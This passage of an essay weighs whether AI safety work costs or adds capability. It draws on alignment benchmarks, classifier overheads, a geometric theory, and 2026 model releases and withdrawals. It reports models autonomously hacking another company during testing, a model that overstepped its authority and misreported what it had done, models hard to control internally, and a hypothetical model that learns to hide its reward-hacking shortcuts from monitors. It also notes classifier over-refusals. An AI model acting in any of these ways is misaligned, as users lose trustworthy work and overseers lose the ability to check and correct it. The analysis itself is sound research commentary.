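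They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, using 1,024 chips. The share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and a stricter score for the safety of its reasoning rose from 38% to 73%. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, or about 10% more wrong answers. Published before-and-after tests on such large models are rare, but R1 was released in January 2025 and the best models are now far ahead of it.

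Developers can also start alignment work earlier, during pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes adding artificial examples about AI behaviour to the text a model learns from at this stage. This improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and the developer could still do the usual alignment training afterwards.

### The same training in two models

The size and even the sign of the tax can depend on which model the researchers choose. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a system that adjusts how strongly alignment training affects a model's output. It predicts the next word with and without the training, then blends the two sets of predictions. At a setting of 0 the training has no effect, at 1 it has its normal effect, and at 2 it has an exaggerated effect. They applied the same method and the same kind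 of preference data to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B.

| Test | Model | Dial at 0, % | Dial at 1, % | Dial at 2, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen | 82.2 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama | 57.0 | 60.7 | 54.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Qwen | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
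| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Llama | 54.3 | 56.9 | 61.1 |

At the normal setting, alignment lowered Qwen's mathematics score by 9.5 points and raised Llama's by 3.6 points, so testing only Llama would have suggested that alignment improves mathematical performance. The two models hardly differed on general knowledge, and both became more truthful.

Zhu and colleagues also traced one loss to a gap in the training data: all the preference data came from conversations with a single reply. As they turned the dial from 0 to 2, Qwen's rating for its first reply in a conversation rose from 7.4 to 8.5 out of 10, but its rating for the second fell from 7.0 to 5.6. They largely fixed this by first giving a Qwen model extra training on longer conversations, which kept its rating for second replies above 7 at every setting.

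### The running cost of safety classifiers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs and outputs. A safety classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It can't reduce the main model's ability at mathematics, but it uses computing power on every request and sometimes blocks a harmless one.

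In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested its classifiers on 10,000 artificially generated attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous information. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. In January 2026 Anthropic described a cheaper system, in which a simple detector reads the main model's internal activity during every conversation and sends only suspicious conversations to a more powerful classifier. This system added about 1% to computing costs and refused about 0.05% of harmless requests.

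Leike expresses a performance tax as extra computing, which fits this case well. Better engineering reduced the tax from about 24% to about 1% within a year. But these classifiers mainly protect against people seeking help with a few kinds of serious harm, such as chemical and biological weapons. They protect much less against a model that pursues the wrong goal in an ordinary-looking task.

### Young's geometric theory

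In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) uses geometry to try to explain why the tax varies so much between tasks. Each layer of a language model represents the text as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer, and that each capability has a direction of its own. Alignment training moves the point by at most B, because developers penalise large changes. The safety gain S is how far the point moves in the safety direction, and the capability change C is how far it moves in the capability direction.

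If the angle between the two directions is α, the greatest possible safety gain for a given capability change is

S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²)

The table gives this maximum when B is 10.

| Capability change | Angle of 60° | Angle of 90° | Angle of 120° |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| +5 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 5.0 |

At 90°, the developer can gain all 10 units of safety without changing capability. At 120°, it can gain 8.7 units without losing capability, but gaining the full 10 lowers capability by 5 units. At 60°, the move that gains the most safety also raises capability by 5 units.

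That last case is a negative tax. Young's condition for a negative tax is that the capability improvement a developer wants must point partly towards safety. With a single capability, this means the angle between the capability and safety directions is less than 90°. At 60°, any capability improvement of up to 8.7 units allows more safety than leaving the capability unchanged.

Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the overlap between the safety direction and the capabilities. For one capability, τ is cos²α. For several, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space they span. If the developer keeps every capability unchanged, the largest safety gain is B√(1 − τ). At 60°, τ is 0.25 and the gain is 8.7, as in the table.

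The "tax rate" τ is also 0.25 at 120°, because squaring removes the minus sign. It therefore measures how strongly safety and capability are connected, but not whether the connection helps or hurts. Young's discussion seems mistaken in describing an angle near zero as the hardest case, where gaining a unit of safety means losing almost a unit of capability. At zero, the formula becomes S = C, so the two rise together; the hardest case is 180°, where one rises as the other falls.

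The theory also predicts what happens as models grow. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated features have to overlap a little. If m capabilities have nothing to do with safety and the space has d dimensions, then under Young's assumptions the tax rate is roughly

τ = τ₀ + m/d

With 100 unrelated capabilities, the second term is 0.024 in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.006 in one with 16,384. The first term, τ₀, comes from the tasks themselves, so making the model bigger doesn't reduce it. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may need the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. The second term stops shrinking if the number of unrelated capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions. Researchers could test this by measuring the overlap for each task in small and large models from the same family.

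Young also argues that keeping a capability fixed can reduce the conflict between two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, when one goal would increase the capability and the other would reduce it. This doesn't improve the best available result, because fixing the capability leaves the developer with fewer options. Suppose the goals' directions are at right angles, and their overlaps with the capability direction are 0.5 and −0.5. When the developer fixes the capability, Young's measure of agreement between the goals rises from 0 to 0.33 because the gains are rescaled, but the most that both goals can gain equally remains 0.71B.

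The theory assumes that safety and capabilities correspond to straight directions, that alignment changes the model only slightly, and that someone has already identified the right safety direction. It describes the model's average behaviour, not the worst behaviour a determined attacker could elicit. Young's paper contains no experiments. Young lists earlier findings that fit the theory, but admits that they would fit any theory in which the trade-off can vary from total to none.

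The results from Zhu and colleagues provide a rough check on the theory. As it predicts, the same training affected some capabilities much more than others. But Llama's mathematics score rose and then fell as they adjusted the setting, whereas movement in a straight line should change it steadily in one direction. The rewriting experiment suggests a different limitation. The formula gives the best possible trade-off, and ordinary training can do much worse. Two versions of the same examples made a model almost equally safe, but one lowered its score by 30 points more than the other.

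### Problems with the measurements

Two of these papers report what looks like the same experiment, with very different results. Huang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal and tested it on MATH-500. The model's score fell from 91.6% to 48.8% in Huang's paper, a tax of about 43 points, and from 92.6% to 74.4% in Xie's, a tax of about 18. Differences in how they ran the training or graded the answers probably explain the gap. Since results can vary this much between papers, a difference of one or two points between methods tested in separate papers is weak evidence that one has a lower tax.

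Safety scores also depend heavily on the test. After training on the R1-ACT collection, the smaller model in the rewriting study gave safe answers 98.4% of the time on three tests, but 40% of its answers on a fourth were harmful.

Researchers outside the big companies also often lack a copy of the model from before its safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the alignment tax between languages, works around this by taking four finished models with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters and removing the internal direction associated with refusing. This is a sensible way to measure the part of the tax that comes from refusals, but it leaves the rest of the models' alignment training in place, so it can't measure the whole tax.

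Most of the evidence comes from models much smaller than the best ones. An exception is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which found that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before alignment training and 74.0% after it, although its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. This suggests that a large company can avoid the losses that researchers cause in small models by training them on 1,000 crude examples. But GPT-4 wasn't a reasoning model, and exams test only some of its abilities.

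*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studied how the number of training examples needed to reach a set target changes with a model's size. It tested models only up to 72 billion parameters, and the trend may not hold for most recent leading open models, which, unlike those tested, use only a small part of their parameters for each word. The paper adds that its measure of training effort leaves out finding the failures in the first place and checking the results, which took 45% to 71% of the computing time in models with 3 billion parameters or more.

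Alignment also involves more than refusing harmful requests, particularly for agents, which can send messages, change files and spend money. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether an agent did the task, stayed within its authority and resisted attempts to take control of it. A test that counts refusals can't detect an agent that completes a harmless task by deleting files it had no permission to touch. The paper also cites a case in which a model trained to resist attacks was less safe than the original. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety, users' preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must fall when another rises.

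Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if training changes what the model reveals. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, such as getting a good mark without properly doing the task, and also penalises written reasoning that mentions them. The model might learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of taking fewer of them. For example, it might take 40 shortcuts both before and after the training, but mention 30 of them before and only 10 after. Anyone who measured safety by reading the model's reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by two thirds.

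## What released and withheld AI systems show

Experiments can measure how much ability a model loses in safety training, but we can't learn from them whether its developer will release it. Customers get no benefit from a model that stays inside the company, however well it scores, so we also need to look at what companies released, restricted and withdrew. There are many examples from 2026.

Most released and withheld AI systems fit both the claim that safety investment lowers what a technology can do and the claim that it raises it. Suppose a company withholds a strong model because it fails a safety test. Customers would have had the model if the company had lower standards, but also if it had known how to train a better-behaved version. To separate the two claims, we can ask whether a developer that cared only about sales would have released the model anyway. If so, the company's own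 standards kept the model from customers. If customers, courts or regulators would have rejected it, even a developer that cared only about sales needed the safety work.

### Why OpenAI stopped some of its training

In July 2026, during an internal benchmark test, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models acted autonomously, according to MacRumors (2026), and Anthropic found that Claude had done something similar. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the suspended jobs one by one and restarted those it could under new controls.

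OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the stricter security brought "great cost and delays" to research. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers tested smaller ones.

A lack of safety measures explains the first stoppage better than high standards do. A company whose software breaks into another company's systems can expect lawsuits and worried customers, so even a careless developer would probably have switched something off. If OpenAI had properly isolated its test machines, it would have had to pay for that but could probably have kept working.

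The new monitoring continually uses computing power. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If the investigators flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a lab with a fixed supply of computing can do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much of that work. Over a year, the lost 17% equals about two months of computing, roughly four times the two-week pause. The overhead varies a lot between jobs and may fall, as it did for Anthropic's classifiers.

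OpenAI also slowed its next model, Astra. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and its safety framework required it to put the right safeguards in place before continuing at full speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. By September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the "critical" threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level, if given suitable tools and access, can find new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every stage.

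GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. The delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI had not announced a release date and would have done some of the testing anyway. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and only a small group of trusted testers got its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Here safety looks more like a cost, because security firms would pay for those abilities. A developer that cared only about sales might have offered them widely, at least until a government objected.

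How much a company will give up for safety also depends on what its rivals do. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. It weakened that commitment in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

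### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's better behaviour as a reason to give it more work, telling customers in *GPT-6 Astra* that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence". It had built a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, that gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's true failure rate could still be above zero. After n independent tests without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n, which is 3% for 100 tests.

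OpenAI had planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it had regressed in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

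Capability and alignment therefore improved together from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, then moved in opposite directions from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1. Looking at only one of these steps could lead to the wrong conclusion about how the two are related. The first step also doesn't prove that alignment work made Astra more capable, because OpenAI changed many other things about the model at the same time.

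OpenAI could probably have sold GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company's standards kept it off the market. OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which overstepped in nearly half of the tests, and GPT-6.1 may have behaved better than that, though it behaved worse than GPT-6. GPT-6.1's lack of alignment also made it less useful, because customers can't rely on a model that misreports its own work, and those who trusted it with long tasks might have lost money before they found out.

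Customers soon got something better. The day after the news broke, Wheatley (2026) reported on a cheaper OpenAI model in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. If GPT-6.2 is at least as capable as the shelved model, the decision delayed that level of ability by about a month.

Further delays are likely. On the day of the shelving, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company doubts that these documents can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

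### Claude Fable 5 and the export-control order

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because the model could both find and exploit security flaws. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with this release.

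The safeguard plainly disadvantaged users whose requests went to the weaker model. But the public had no access to a model of this class before, so the fairer comparison may be with having only the weaker model. Suppose that an answer from the weaker model is worth 80% as much as one from Fable 5, and that the safeguard reroutes 5% of a typical user's requests. That user gets 99% of the value of the unrestricted model, compared with 80% from the weaker model alone. A security researcher with 60% of requests rerouted gets 88%. These percentages are illustrative, but under any such figures the safeguard reduces the model's value much more for some users than for others, and nearly everyone gains if the alternative was no release.

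That last condition is the weak point. A developer that cared only about sales could have released Mythos to everybody in April, and compared with that, the safeguards and the two-month wait only made customers worse off. Such a release might not have lasted, though, given what the government did next.

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order issued in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), published by the legal website Lawfare, describes the episode and argues that the government now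 has a licensing system in practice.

On one reading, government safety policy took two working products away from paying customers for nearly three weeks. On another, the models lacked some assurance that the government needed, and would have stayed on sale if Anthropic had supplied it in advance. The second reading holds only if Anthropic could have known what assurance would be enough. In August, officials briefed selected companies on their framework, but Axios reported that it was still unclear how long reviews would take or who would carry them out. By early November, the administration was refusing to publish information about the framework, according to The Information. The 1947 signalling order, by contrast, specified a speed and a list of approved devices, so American railroads could work out what compliance would cost. An AI developer can't build to a standard it hasn't seen, so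 the first reading seems stronger here.

### Stronger models inside the companies

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

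If the employees are right, this is the best AI example so far of the enabling claim, because the companies already have the capability but can't sell it until they can control it. They are in the position of a railway whose locomotive can pull a hundred cars but whose brakes can hold only fifty. Alternatively, safety-minded staff may be keeping useful products from the public that a less cautious company would ship.

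"Many" doesn't give a number, and employees who worry about safety may be more willing to talk to reporters. Their doubts could also be right about today's models but out of date within months, as the doubts about freight brakes were after the first Burlington trials. The company can still use a withheld model for research and programming, so it may benefit from capabilities its customers don't have. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would widen that gap without removing the risks that Anthropic mentioned.

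### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, is the closest transport case, because its cars are AI systems that carry the public with a regulator's permission. Fortune reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that, by Waymo's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 than comparable human drivers would have had. It also reports that the company gives more than half a million rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024.

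This growth supports the enabling claim. Waymo gathered evidence from ordinary trips, and regulators let it carry more people in more places, much as reliable engines opened ocean routes to twin-engine aircraft. The history of its rival Cruise also supports the claim. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Money also mattered, since Waymo's owner was willing to bear losses for longer.

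On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a section closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody had crashed or been hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

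I think the obstacle reading is more convincing here, because a car that can't recognise a closed road is bad at driving as well as unsafe, and Waymo needs to correct that to offer the service at all. Waymo could still fairly argue that the ban does harm. If its cars are nearly as safe on freeways as they are overall, passengers who switch to human drivers may suffer more injuries than the ban prevents.

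The injury record and the ban are consistent. An average over 270 million miles is weak evidence about rare situations such as a police roadblock on a freeway. It is also weak evidence about deaths, because American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. We would expect about three over that distance, so one or two fatal crashes more or fewer would change the comparison completely.

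### Whether distrust limits business use

If unreliability holds back AI, we should see businesses giving agents less work than the agents could do. The reason would usually be the time needed to check their work. Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours and an undetected mistake takes 20 hours to fix. On average, using an agent saves 8 hours, minus the checking time, minus 20 hours times the chance of an undetected mistake.

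| Agent | Checking, hours | Chance of an undetected mistake | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 10% | 4.0 |
| More reliable | 1 | 2% | 6.6 |
| Misreports its work | 6 | 10% | 0.0 |

All three agents could score equally well on a benchmark of the task. But the last saves the employee nothing, because they can't rely on its account of what it did and have to go through nearly everything again. An alignment fault like GPT-6.1 Astra's could cancel the value of greater ability in this way.

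Surveys give this some support. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025, and about a third named the quality of agents' work as the biggest barrier to putting them into use. Respondents were already interested in agents, so they don't represent business in general. Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers is harder to reconcile with the idea that distrust limits use. The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI tools rose from 31% to 46% in a year, yet the share using or planning to use them rose from 76% to 84%. People will evidently use a tool they don't trust if they can easily check its work.

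Two studies from 2026 measured output, not opinions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Slow checking could explain much of that gap, but so could a shortage of good software ideas or changes too small to be worth a release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. AI's reliability did not stop this company from using far more of it, at least for work that other programmers could inspect.

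None of this measures how much more business an agent would get if it were, say, half as likely to overstep. A company could test this by offering some customers a more reliable agent and others a more capable one at the same price, then comparing how much work each group delegated.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days might cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed rules for leading labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, which gives a sense of what might change during that wait.

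If that rate is steady, the cost falls by a factor of 13^(d/365) in d days, which is 1.5 for 60 days and 1.9 for 90. Work that costs $100 at the start of the wait would cost $66 after 60 days or $53 after 90.

Epoch's figure describes the price of a fixed level of ability, whereas Amodei's rule would delay the arrival of a higher level, so it would be wrong to conclude that the wait wastes a third to a half of AI's value. Prices would also keep falling during the wait, because engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run and chip makers could still deliver better chips. Companies could still sell the models they had.

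Repeated waits slow progress more than a single one. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every 180 days and makes no progress on the next one while it waits. Each cycle then takes 240 to 270 days, and progress runs at two thirds to three quarters of its old speed. If price cuts depended entirely on new models, the yearly fall in price would shrink from 13-fold to between 5.5-fold and 6.9-fold. The real slowdown should be smaller, because price cuts have other sources and developers could do some of their usual testing during the wait.

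A developer that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says its own pauses hurt it competitively and argues that common rules would let each lab know what its rivals had to do. If every developer waits equally long, most of each developer's loss disappears, because nobody loses customers to a rival for waiting. But society still gets each new model later, along with any medicine or invention that depends on it.

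A wait could make up for that lost time if it prevented a longer stoppage. Suppose a serious incident would halt development for 180 days. To save time on average, a 60-day wait would have to cut the chance of such an incident by more than 33 percentage points, and a 90-day wait by more than 50. Those are large reductions. A 180-day halt is also much longer than OpenAI's two-week pause in training the models it planned to release next, although some of its other work was still on hold in mid-August. Waiting probably wouldn't get developers to the next model any sooner, so the case for it has to rest mainly on the harm it could prevent.

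## Arguments for and against applying the railway lesson to AI

The argument that safety investment will help AI as it helped railways has four steps:

1. Railway safety equipment relaxed a limit on the speed, weight or number of trains.
2. Unreliable or misaligned behaviour limits what people can use AI for in a similar way.
3. Alignment work makes AI behave better and so relaxes that limit.
4. AI developers therefore gain by investing in alignment.

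Railway history only partly supports the first step. Better brakes and signals raised the limit, but many lines ran trains well below it, and some American railroads ran trains at 80 mph without waiting for the equipment. The second step is true of some uses of AI. An agent that misreports its work saves little time, because its user has to check everything. But companies use unreliable AI heavily where checking is easy. Most of the published debate is about whether alignment work makes AI more useful and whether developers gain from doing it.

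### Writers who compare AI with railways and brakes

A 2026 blog post, *No Brakes, No Speed*, makes the comparison directly: "Better brakes, faster lap times." Its main example is the steam boiler. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 workers. Massachusetts passed an inspection law in 1907, and in 1914 American mechanical engineers published a code that states later adopted. The post argues that steam power then spread because factory owners, insurers and towns could trust boilers they hadn't built. It says AI agents should also need an independent certificate.

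The dates don't fit this story well. Steam already supplied about four fifths of the power in American factories in 1900, and electric motors were replacing it by 1914. The post has better evidence from an insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, which began requiring inspections in 1866. The boilers it insured failed much less often than others, but Hartford could also turn away the worst boilers, which may explain some of the difference.

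The argument about trust doesn't depend on those dates. If 1,000 customers each spend 40 hours checking an AI agent, the total is 40,000 hours. If one inspector spends 2,000 hours checking it and each customer then needs only four, the total is 6,000. Much of this saving disappears if every customer's installation needs its own certificate.

*We've Seen This Before*, an essay by a transport consultant, uses British railways to argue that AI companies won't regulate themselves. It says railway companies knew interlocking, block working and brakes would prevent nearly all crashes, but delayed until Parliament acted after the Armagh disaster. This overstates the delay for interlocking, which was 90% complete by then. But if the essay is right about the rest, the equipment wasn't profitable enough for companies to fit it without legislation, which is evidence against the idea that AI developers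 will gain by investing in safety.

Howell, an opponent of AI regulation, compares AI rules in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* to the man with a red flag who supposedly had to walk in front of early motor cars. But Britain's flag rule was aimed at steam traction engines. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that governments regulated the effects of railways, such as rates and worker safety, rather than the tracks and switches. But Britain's 1889 Act let the government order companies to interlock their switches with their signals, and the American Act of 1893 protected workers by requiring particular kinds of equipment.

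People have found a railway or motoring example to support almost every policy on AI. Such comparisons can suggest what to look for, but the evidence has to come from studying AI.

### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, made the best-known case in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. It had surveyed more than a hundred alignment researchers, and a significant majority didn't think alignment and capabilities were mutually exclusive. AE Studio assumes that companies will keep building more powerful AI whatever safety researchers say. The most valuable alignment methods would therefore be those companies must adopt to stay competitive, even if they care nothing about safety.

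The essay's main example is RLHF, which all leading developers use because it makes their models more useful. But RLHF usually teaches a model both to do what users ask and to refuse harmful requests. Suppose customers rate a pretrained model at 50 out of 100, a version trained only to be helpful at 80, and a version that also refuses harmful requests at 78. The last version has a negative tax of 28 points compared with the pretrained model, but a positive tax of 2 points compared with the purely helpful one.

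A developer might still lose money by selling the purely helpful version, because few companies would want to use it for customer service. Nathan Labenz, who tested such a version of GPT-4 before its release, found that it would suggest assassinations as a way to slow AI progress.

AE Studio's second example was OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024 that scored about four times as high as its predecessor on a test of resisting harmful requests. AE Studio took this as evidence that rewarding each step of a model's reasoning improves both safety and ability. But OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way, and DeepSeek later built R1, a comparable model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. AE Studio also hoped that researchers could build concern for others' interests into an AI's goals, but this was still an idea for future research.

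AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (2025) lists ten papers as further evidence. Four mainly improve accuracy in mathematics, common-sense questions or planning, which a company would normally call capability research. A fifth, by Lin and colleagues, studies averaging parameters, which reduces the tax but does not generally make it negative. A sixth describes a way to balance several goals of alignment training, including humour, and a seventh describes a way to steer a model's behaviour more precisely. The other three describe a small model that corrects a larger model's answers, a model that criticises answers, and training that improves the accuracy of answers based on retrieved documents.

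The correcting model, Aligner, is probably the best example, because it made answers both more helpful and less harmful. But a developer has to run it as well as the main model, which takes extra computing. The list supports the claim that some methods improve both safety and usefulness. We can't use it to estimate how common such methods are, because AE Studio chose the papers to make its case and was asking for government support for alignment research.

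The same essay compares alignment with the F-16 fighter, whose designers insisted on a light aircraft when military leaders thought the idea naive. The F-16 was a great success, but its designers made it light to win fights. The example therefore provides little evidence about whether safety measures improve performance.

### Alignment windfalls

Staff at Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, have made a similar argument using the term "alignment windfall". They define this as an investment that a company expects will help align very powerful future AI and also make money within 3 to 12 months. An alignment tax has the same long-term benefit but loses money over that period.

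Their main example is Elicit's own product, which divides a research task into steps modelled on a systematic review. In a systematic review, researchers follow a set procedure to search for studies, select them and extract the results. Small models do the steps, so people can check each one. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so the company has a commercial reason to make its system accurate and easy to inspect.

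This plausibly explains why one company invests in reliability, but it includes no figures for how much the method improved accuracy or sales. It also assumes the method will help with much more powerful AI. Developers have since made most of their progress by training large models to reason for longer, and it is harder for people to check every step of that reasoning.

The argument is most useful in explaining why windfalls might go unused. Start-ups mostly look for improvements that will pay off within a month or two, and companies keep their discoveries secret. Publicly funded researchers could therefore find profitable safety methods that companies had missed. But a company that already knows a method will pay for itself within a year doesn't need a subsidy to use it.

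### Why safe AI could still cost more

Alignment work can improve today's products without making safe AI cheaper to build than unsafe AI. One reader of AE Studio's 2024 essay raised this objection about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Suppose that unsafe transformative AI would cost $100 billion to build and a safe version $150 billion. New alignment methods then improve ordinary products and reduce these costs to $70 billion and $110 billion. Customers get better models, but a careless developer still saves $40 billion by building the unsafe version, and the safe version now costs 57% more, compared with 50% before.

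AE Studio accepted the distinction but said it was looking for methods that would make the safe design the competitive choice, which in this example means reducing its cost to below $70 billion. None of its examples comes close to showing that this is possible.

Methods that make AI both safer and more capable might also bring dangerous AI closer. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and researchers need twelve years to learn how to control it. A method that saves three years of alignment work and brings dangerous AI forward by one year closes the two-year gap. If it brings dangerous AI forward by four years, the gap grows to three. RLHF could have narrowed or widened the gap, since it also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted a great deal of investment. AE Studio answers that companies are racing ahead anyway, but this is a good answer only if they would soon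 have found the same method themselves.

AE Studio suggests that governments give computing credits or grants to companies that adopt good alignment methods. If officials defined alignment as broadly as AE Studio does in its list of ten papers, companies could receive this support just for making their models better at mathematics.

Developers might still gain from safety by avoiding a disaster. John Thornhill argues in *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026) that, without stronger safeguards, a disaster could cause a furious public backlash and excessive regulation. But a backlash would affect the whole industry, while each company pays for its own precautions. Suppose one of five equal companies spends $1 billion on a precaution that would save the industry $3 billion on average. Its share of the saving is only $600 million, so it loses money by acting alone.

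In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) accepts that safety is costly and concludes that companies can afford it only if they have a lead over their rivals and some market power. Race models can't show whether safety has to be costly, because models such as the one in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* assume a trade-off between safety and performance.

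### How the tax could change as AI improves

People who disagree about the alignment tax may be thinking of different stages of AI development. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) asks how much safety work a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a lasting solution that takes little work. For example, fire-resistant materials can prevent many fires, even in buildings much larger than those they were first used in. Other problems keep growing. Computer security needs constant work because each advance in computing gives attackers new ways in.

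He measures both capability and safety by the total spent on them so far, and defines the tax as safety spending divided by capability spending. The table uses invented figures to show three possible patterns.

| Capability spending, $ billion | Safety needed: lasting solution | Safety needed: growing problem | Safety needed: peak, then steady cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 (1%) | 0.01 (1%) | 0.01 (1%) |
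| 10 | 5 (50%) | 0.5 (5%) | 1 (10%) |
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 10 (10%) | 50 (50%) |
| 1,000 | 5 (0.5%) | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| 10,000 | 5 (0.05%) | 4,000 (40%) | 1,000 (10%) |

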